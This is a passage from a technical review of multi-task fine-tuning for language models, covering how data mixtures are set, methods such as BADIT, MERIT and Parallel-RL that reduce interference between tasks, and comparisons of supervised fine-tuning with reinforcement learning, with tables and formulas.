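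Other methods change the shares during training. *mSFT* (Koh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains on all the datasets until one begins to overfit, returns to the saved model that did best on that dataset, and continues without it. The paper reports consistent gains over four baselines on ten benchmarks. *DynamixSFT* repeatedly estimates which dataset would improve the model most at that moment and samples it more often, while staying close to the original proportions. Its gain was at most 2.2% across ten benchmarks.

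### Does the share matter, or the amount?

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, fine-tuned LLaMA models on math, code and general conversations. They compared training on one kind of data with training on all three, and reduced all the datasets by the same factor. In a second experiment, they mixed German-English translation, question answering and recognition of names in text. These are results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

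| Test | Fraction of data | Trained alone | Trained in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | All | 49.1 | 47.5 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 1/256 | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| German to English | All | 50 | 46 |
| German to English | 1/8 | 41 | 45 |
| Question answering (WebQSP) | All | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| Question answering (WebQSP) | 1/8 | 49.1 | 56.9 |

Mixing helped when data were scarce and did some harm when they were plentiful. The mixture contained every example from the single-task run plus those of the other tasks, so the losses cannot come from other tasks' examples replacing the task's own. However, some of the losses are small, and the study gives only one score per setting for most tests.

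Dong and colleagues conclude that the amount of each kind of data matters more than the ratio between them. Changing how much conversation data was used barely affected math scores as long as the amount of math data stayed the same. Code scores varied more, perhaps because the conversations also contained code. In another comparison, the mixture had 6,883 math examples and either 1,251 or 6,883 code examples. The HumanEval score was about 9.1% in both cases, although the share of code was more than three times as large in the second.

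Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, seem to find the opposite. They trained on 51 mixtures drawn from programming, math, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. Training on one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and training on three worked best with larger ones. Programming and math helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other.

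The two results are compatible if a new task in Jung and Jung's mixtures takes examples away from the others, whereas Dong and colleagues add its examples on top. Under a power law like the one Li and colleagues use, halving a task's data raises its loss by

$$C\,n^{-\beta}\,(2^{\beta} - 1)$$

where $n$ is the original amount. This cost shrinks as $n$ grows, so a developer with a large budget gives up less by making room for another task. Siboni and Rostami point out that the same trend would appear if the average effect of adding a task changed with the budget.

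### Shares for tasks outside the mixture

Most of these studies choose or compare shares by how well the model does on tasks it has trained on:

| Study | Basis for the shares | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| T5 experiments | Dataset sizes, with a cap or temperature | Training tasks, and omitted tasks after fine-tuning on them |
| Shaham and colleagues | Dataset sizes, with a temperature | Trained language pairs |
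| Li and colleagues | Predicted loss on the training domains | Training domains, and benchmarks mostly of similar skills |
| Dong and colleagues | Amounts set by the researchers | Trained skills, and other math and programming tests |
| Jung and Jung | Combinations set by the researchers | The same five tasks |

*ADAPT* (2025) also belongs in this group because it learns the shares of 20 task types from the loss on new examples of those types. *SMART* bases its shares on how similar the tasks' prompts are, and reports better results than both equal and size-proportional sampling.

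Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, come closer to a test on unseen tasks. They fine-tune one model on each of 309 tasks and measure how well each model predicts the answers to the other tasks. From this they calculate a similarity $S_{ij}$ for every pair and choose the shares that maximize

$$\beta\sum_i w_i \sum_j S_{ij} \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,w_i w_j$$

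The first sum favors tasks that resemble many others, and the second penalizes spending the budget on near-duplicates. Because the original similarities leave out each task's similarity to itself, the best solution puts the whole budget on a single task. Adding a constant for self-similarity spreads the shares out. The researchers calculated one mixture without using any test benchmark, and it beat the simple rules on outside benchmarks in three model families. Those benchmarks may still resemble some of the 309 tasks. The method also assigns each pair of tasks a single similarity, although transfer between two tasks often depends on the direction.

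Li and colleagues' formula cannot choose shares for a held-out task at all. Such a task has no training data, so $N_i = 0$ and the predicted loss becomes

$$L_i \approx C_i\left(k_i N^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

which is the same for every mixture of a given size. Choosing shares for an unseen task requires a separate estimate for each training task, as in Siboni and Rostami's map. When they added each task's share to their model, its predictions did not improve: it explained 74% of the variation on Qwen3-32B, compared with 77% from knowing only which tasks were present. But because they always split the examples equally, a task's share depended only on how many others were in the mixture. Their runs therefore do not show what would happen if a helpful task received, say, half of the examples and the others divided the rest.

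## Which training methods reduce interference?

Besides adjusting each task's share of the training data, a developer can change the training method to reduce interference. ProMoT puts the answer format into a removable prompt, value-matrix tuning trains only the value matrices in each attention layer, and PCGrad edits conflicting gradients. Mixing in pretraining text helps preserve older skills. Other methods give conflicting tasks separate parameters or separate training runs, put solved examples in the training inputs, or train on rewards instead of target answers.

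### Separate parameters for "basic abilities"

If tasks interfere because they change the same parameters, giving them different parameters should reduce interference. A mixture of experts adds several small modules (experts) and a router that sets how much each one contributes. In LoRAMoE, every expert is a LoRA. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* tested LoRAMoE on 15 tasks from the *Super-NaturalInstructions* collection and found that the tasks still used many of the same experts. This overlap was unavoidable because the paper counted the top four of eight experts for every task, which means each expert was counted for half the tasks on average. The paper also found that tasks share most of the neurons they activate, but sharing alone does not show that the tasks harm each other.

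The paper's own method, BADIT, assigns experts to groups of parameters rather than to tasks. It begins with a singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple terms, from the strongest to the weakest:

$$W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term is a column vector times a row vector, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. BADIT divides the strongest terms among $K$ experts, with $r$ terms each, and freezes the rest as $\widehat W$:

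$$W_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k A_k B_k + \widehat W$$

The routing weights $\alpha_k$ start at 1, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. Ordinary LoRA trains a new addition to the weights, whereas BADIT trains the strongest parts of the original weights. During training, it regroups the terms as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of every trainable term and scale it to length 1.
2. Cluster the gradients into $K$ groups by direction.
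3. Replace the groups' average directions with similar directions that are perpendicular to one another.
4. Assign each term to the direction it matches best, with exactly $r$ terms per group.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the groups stop changing, or at most ten times. The groups become the new experts.

After regrouping, each expert is meant to represent one "basic ability", and every task is meant to combine several of them. Regrouping changes only which terms share a routing weight from then on, not the model's output. The paper reports that the gradients of different experts stayed about 90 degrees apart, but this is partly a result of the sorting.

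The table averages the published ROUGE scores over six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with five runs each. GainLoRA is an earlier method for reducing interference. The middle column compares the mixture with training on each task separately.

| Method | All tasks mixed | Change from separate training | One task after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 52.84 | −1.1 | 45.93 |
| LoRAMoE | 52.85 | −1.0 | 46.53 |
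| GainLoRA | 52.57 | −1.5 | 46.26 |
| BADIT | 54.71 | +0.7 | 48.94 |

BADIT's main reported lead over GainLoRA, 2.68 points, comes from training on the tasks one after another. When the tasks are mixed, the lead is 2.1 points, and GainLoRA does slightly worse than plain LoRA. Only BADIT turned the small loss from mixing into a small gain on all six models. On the three largest models, removing the regrouping lowered the mixture score by 1.1 points on average, and starting from ordinary LoRA experts instead of the strongest terms lowered it by 0.7.

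BADIT took about 1.6 times as long to train as LoRA in the sequential experiments, and the regrouping accounts for almost half of the extra time. The main results cover only new examples of the 15 training tasks, not the model's other abilities. Those abilities may be at particular risk, because they could also depend on the strong terms that BADIT changes.

### Separate training runs, merged once

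Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, divide the data instead of the parameters. Their method, MERIT, has five steps:

1. Compute an average gradient for each dataset on the starting model, using up to 200 examples.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of datasets. Then use principal component analysis to find the main patterns of disagreement, called axes.
3. Split the datasets in half along the first axis, then split each half along the next. One, two or three axes give two, four or eight groups with roughly equal numbers of examples.
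4. Fine-tune a copy of the starting model on each group, with no communication between runs.
5. Average the weights of the resulting models, in proportion to how many tokens each one trained on.

Averaging two models' weights could easily produce a worse model than either. Choi and Kim argue that it works when the models stay in the same valley of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter and equals $\tfrac12\theta^2$, and two runs end at $\theta_1 = 3$ and $\theta_2 = -1$. Their losses are 4.5 and 0.5, or 2.5 on average. The averaged parameter is 1, which has a loss of 0.5. In general, for a valley with curvature $\lambda$, averaging two runs improves on their mean loss by

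$$\frac{\lambda}{8}\,(\theta_1 - \theta_2)^2$$

The gain is largest when the separately trained models differ along steep directions, which is why MERIT puts conflicting datasets in different runs. But the formula compares the merged model's loss with the average loss of the separate models, not with the loss from joint training, which might have reached $\theta = 0$ and a loss of zero.

MERIT fits the training data less closely than joint training does, so a better fit does not explain why it works. After one pass through the data, the merged four-group model had a training loss of 1.17, compared with 0.56 for the jointly trained model, and its weights had moved only 38% as far from the starting model.

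Choi and Kim trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text, on 136 tasks. The table shows its scores on eight benchmarks. LLaVA-W has open-ended questions about pictures, and TextVQA has questions about text in pictures. The "soup" averages two models that were each trained on all the data, so it needs twice as much training.

| Training | LLaVA-W | TextVQA | Average of other six | Average of all eight |
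|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 61.2 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| Joint | 41.9 | 68.0 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Random split, eight groups | 42.2 | 73.7 | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| Soup of two full runs | 45.0 | 68.9 | 54.8 | 55.4 |
| MERIT, eight groups | 52.0 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 57.0 |

MERIT beat joint training by 2.7 points, and about four fifths of that gain came from LLaVA-W and TextVQA. A random split produced most of the TextVQA gain but almost none of the LLaVA-W gain. Choi and Kim report that jointly trained models gave short, generic answers to LLaVA-W's questions, which looks like format specialization. Wang and colleagues' shuffled-label test suggests that the earliest gradients mostly reflect answer format, so MERIT may partly be sorting datasets by format.

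The trade-off was clearer in a larger experiment that started from a strong 7-billion-parameter model. Joint training on 1.6 million examples lowered the score on LLaVA-W, which tests open-ended answers, from 67.1 to 50.2, while MERIT kept it at 66.2. MERIT's overall average was 0.6 points higher than joint training's, but its average on the other seven benchmarks was 1.6 points lower because it learned less, notably in visual math problems. Each method was run only once.

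The main comparison leaves out a simple control: averaging the weights of the jointly trained model with those of the starting model. This would also keep the weights closer to their starting values. If it preserved the open-ended answers equally well, there would be less reason to split the data.

With text alone, sorting by conflict made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on 66 FLAN tasks, averaged 58.4 on eight benchmarks after MERIT's four-way split and 58.3 after a random split into four groups. Joint training averaged 57.6, or 58.3 with two passes. Four of the eight benchmarks are in the original FLAN collection, so they may not have been held out. One of these, the yes-or-no question set BoolQ, showed by far the largest gain from training.

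On the 3-billion-parameter model, MERIT took about 24% longer than one pass of joint training, plus about two hours to compute the gradients. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the extra time was 0.8%. PCGrad would have needed more memory than the researchers' machines had, because it keeps a gradient for each of the 136 tasks.

### Solved examples in the training input

Neither BADIT nor MERIT trains a model to use examples in its input, although fine-tuning can weaken that ability. A direct remedy is to include solved examples during training. The developer draws $k+1$ examples of a task, shows the model the first $k$ with their answers, and computes the loss on the last answer:

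$$-\log P_\theta(y_{k+1} \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})$$

MetaICL, which Min, Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model on many tasks. For each training input, it picks a task and includes examples drawn at random from that task. The aim is a model that can learn an unseen task from examples in its input, and the researchers tested this on held-out tasks.

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, found that when a model is fine-tuned with solved examples in its input, the choice of examples determines what it learns. They fine-tuned four Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to translate English into German, Hindi, Tamil or Lithuanian, with up to five example translations in each training input. At test time, they varied how closely the examples resembled the sentence to translate.

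A model trained with random examples scored almost the same whether its test examples were unrelated to the sentence being translated or very similar to it. With very similar examples, it did worse than a model fine-tuned without examples. This is probably because a random sentence pair rarely helps with translating another sentence. Every input also belongs to the same task, so the examples don't tell the model what to do. The model can lower its loss by learning to translate, but gains little from comparing the new sentence with the examples. A measure of how much the model used relevant examples fell steadily during training.

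**Similar examples.** Other models were trained with the most similar sentences from the training data as examples. They used close matches well but did worse than the other fine-tuned models when there were none. They also copied more from the examples. When given a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report, one model repeated the Tamil translation of an example about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison, which shared only the word "Iraq" with the sentence it had to translate.

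Near-identical examples made this problem worse. When Malu and colleagues added a paraphrase of every training sentence and its correct translation, models trained on the most similar examples did well when given close matches but scored much lower without them. If the answer is always in the input, a model can reach a low loss without learning to translate.

### Mixing the examples

Malu and colleagues' remedy is to vary the examples so that neither ignoring nor copying them always works. In their main setting:

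- Half of the training inputs contain only random examples.
- A quarter contain the most similar examples available.
- A quarter contain one example chosen for its similarity, with random examples for the rest.
- In a tenth of the inputs of the first two kinds, a paraphrase of the question with the correct answer replaces one example.

The resulting models were among the best at every level of similarity. They learned to translate about as well as models trained with random examples, kept using relevant examples, and copied less than models trained with similar examples. The results were much the same for turning questions into database queries and for converting requests in Spanish, German and French into a formal representation.

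The paraphrases mattered for questions with very close matches, and the naturally similar examples mattered for questions with moderately close ones. The evidence for combining similar and random examples within one input is weaker. In the tests that isolated this effect, a plain mixture of random and similar inputs did just as well without the paraphrases.

For 50,000 training examples, finding similar sentences took about 25 minutes on 32 processors, and generating the paraphrases with another model took about 1.2 hours. Longer inputs also slow each training step, and the study does not compare the methods at equal compute.

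Each model was trained on a single task, with no held-out tasks. The results therefore show how to keep a model using examples on a task it was trained on, but not how to reduce interference between tasks. In a mixture of tasks, the model can identify its task even from random examples of that task, so they may be more useful than they were here.

### Rewards instead of target answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on math, science, logic puzzles and code. They trained a LoRA adapter for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, either on all four tasks together or on one task after another.

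| Training | Math | Science | Logic | Code | Mean change in points | Mean relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 | – | – |
| SFT, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 | +2.4 | +7.4% |
| SFT, in sequence | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 | −7.9 | −23.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 | +4.3 | +12.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, in sequence | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 | +8.1 | +24.9% |

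The paper's headline figures for training in sequence are a decline of 23.1% with SFT and a gain of 24.9% with reinforcement learning. Both are means of relative changes. For SFT, the calculation is

$$\frac{-5.9 - 10.9 - 71.0 - 4.7}{4} \approx -23.1$$

Logic accounts for the −71.0. Without logic, the average decline is about 7%. The gain from reinforcement learning depends much less on logic and is still about 20% without it.

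The logic result is also strange. If later training overwrites earlier skills, the model should have best retained logic, the last of the four tasks in the sequence. Training on logic alone had raised the score from 31 to 35. Something other than ordinary forgetting must have contributed, perhaps a change in how the model wrote its answers.

The difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning is smaller when a developer can train on all tasks together. Zhu and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model this way. SFT improved every task and raised the average of six benchmarks by 4.7 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 5.6. Training a separate SFT model for each task raised the average by only 3.8 points, so mixing the tasks caused no negative transfer on average.

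The researchers also trained on one task at a time and tested on the other three. SFT lowered scores on these held-out tasks by 5.1 points on average, while reinforcement learning raised them by 2.3. Logic again accounts for much of the SFT loss, which is 2.6 points without it.

Besides having a different objective, SFT used reasoning written by other models, mostly different training questions, and a learning rate about three times as high. The experiment therefore compares two realistic training recipes, but it cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from rewards.

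### Why centering removes the shared part

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the gradients. Their main reinforcement learning method, GRPO, generates a group of $G$ answers to each question, 16 in these experiments. It compares each answer's reward $r_k$ with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$\hat A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

This number is called the advantage. It is positive for answers that are better than the group's average and negative for worse ones, and the advantages in a group always add up to zero. Let $s_k = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_k \mid x)$ be the direction that makes answer $k$ more likely. Write it as the group's average direction $\bar s$ plus a difference $d_k$. The update is then

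$$\frac1G\sum_k \hat A_k s_k = \bar s\;\frac1G\sum_k \hat A_k + \frac1G\sum_k \hat A_k d_k = \frac1G\sum_k \hat A_k d_k$$

The average direction disappears because the advantages add up to zero. Suppose a group has two answers, one right and one wrong, with directions (5, 1) and (5, −1). The first number might be a push toward a format that both answers use. SFT on the right answer moves the parameters along (5, 1), mostly toward the format. The advantages are +1 and −1, so GRPO moves them along

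$$\tfrac12\big[(5, 1) - (5, -1)\big] = (0, 1)$$

Reinforcement learning can still teach a format when the format affects the reward. If the right answer used the format and the wrong answers didn't, the training updates toward the format would not cancel out.

Centering is probably not the main reason for the difference, however. When a model samples answers from its own probabilities, the average direction is zero even without centering:

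$$\sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

When a model trains on answers it samples itself, the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero in expectation, so centering the rewards removes only what chance leaves in a small group. (Zhu and colleagues' sampling settings favor likely answers, so the average in their runs is not exactly zero.) In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the answers come from elsewhere, and nothing forces the average to be zero. The source of the answers may therefore matter more than whether the rewards are centered.

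The measured weight changes fit this account. Their average length was 7.4 with SFT and about 0.03 with reinforcement learning. The cosine similarities between changes for different tasks were at least about 0.1 in absolute value with SFT and around 0.00001 with reinforcement learning. But Zhu and colleagues treat any large similarity as interference, even a positive one, which would normally mean that two tasks help each other. Their theory sets upper limits on the interference and shows that SFT gradients for different tasks must point in similar directions if one shared direction dominates them all, but neither result predicts which tasks will get worse.

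### Parallel-RL

If the changes for different tasks barely overlap, it should be possible to make them separately and add them up. Parallel-RL does this in three steps:

1. Train a copy of the model on each task with reinforcement learning.
2. Subtract the original weights from each copy and add all the differences to the original model.
3. Optionally, train the merged model briefly, on 5% as many examples as the original training set.

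The table gives the average gain, in points, over the original model on six benchmarks when the researchers trained all parameters. The first row gives the result of using a different model for each task.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models, reinforcement learning | +9.3 | +6.5 |
| Parallel-RL, differences added | +6.6 | +3.3 |
| Parallel-RL with brief extra training | +10.7 | +8.0 |
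| Reinforcement learning in sequence | +10.2 | +7.5 |
| SFT models, differences added | −9.2 | −16.4 |

Zhu and colleagues report that simple addition retained about 95% of the separate models' performance. That percentage is based on whole scores, and the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model would already get 77% by the same measure. Addition kept about 70% of the smaller model's gain over its untrained score and half of the larger model's. Adding the changes therefore loses some performance, even though they may be almost perpendicular, but the brief extra training more than recovered the loss.

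Merging SFT models failed badly in Zhu and colleagues' experiments but worked in MERIT. Each of MERIT's runs covers many datasets, and Choi and Kim checked that the loss did not rise on the path between the resulting models. Zhu and colleagues' SFT models each learned one task from long reasoning texts, and their weights may have ended up too far apart to merge.

The best merging rule also differs between Parallel-RL and MERIT. TIES, which drops small weight changes and resolves disagreements in sign, improved Parallel-RL. In Choi and Kim's 7-billion-parameter experiment with MERIT, TIES and three other rules scored 5 to 15 points lower than plain averaging. Choi and Kim suggest that each of MERIT's models holds information that the others lack, and that trimming destroys it.

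Parallel-RL lets a developer train tasks on separate machines and remove a task later. Removing a task's change from the smaller merged model lowered that task's score by 7.1 points on average and raised the other tasks' scores by about half a point. But reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score answers, which is easy to automate for math but not for summaries or translations. The model must also write 16 answers per question, each up to about 8,000 tokens long.

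### When reinforcement learning also interferes

Zhu and colleagues found an exception to the claim in their paper's title when they merged a model trained on games such as Sudoku and mazes with their math or code model. Merging with the math model lowered math performance by 4.0% and game performance by 6.0%, compared with the separate models. Merging with the code model lowered code performance by 3.3% and game performance by 4.9%. More varied sampling during training also increased interference, even though it improved the math model on its own.

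Siboni and Rostami cite three other 2026 studies as evidence that reinforcement learning on one domain often makes a model worse at others: *A Local Perturbation Theory for Cross-Domain Interference and Recovery in Multi-Domain RL*, by Yang, Ding and Xiong; *Harmony in Diversity*, by Yu, Luo and colleagues; and *One Step, One Lead*, by Lin, Wang and colleagues.

These findings need not contradict Zhu and colleagues' results. Their main experiments use four kinds of reasoning problem and two sizes of one model, both already trained to reason step by step on a stronger model's answers. Skills such as checking intermediate results may help with all four tasks. Domains that reward very different behavior, such as short answers in one and long reasoning in another, are more likely to conflict.

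How well Zhu and colleagues' mixed reinforcement learning worked also depends on the baseline. It clearly improved on the original model, but it scored lower than separate reinforcement learning models, by 0.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.9 at 7 billion. This is a small amount of negative transfer, even though the tasks were unusually compatible.
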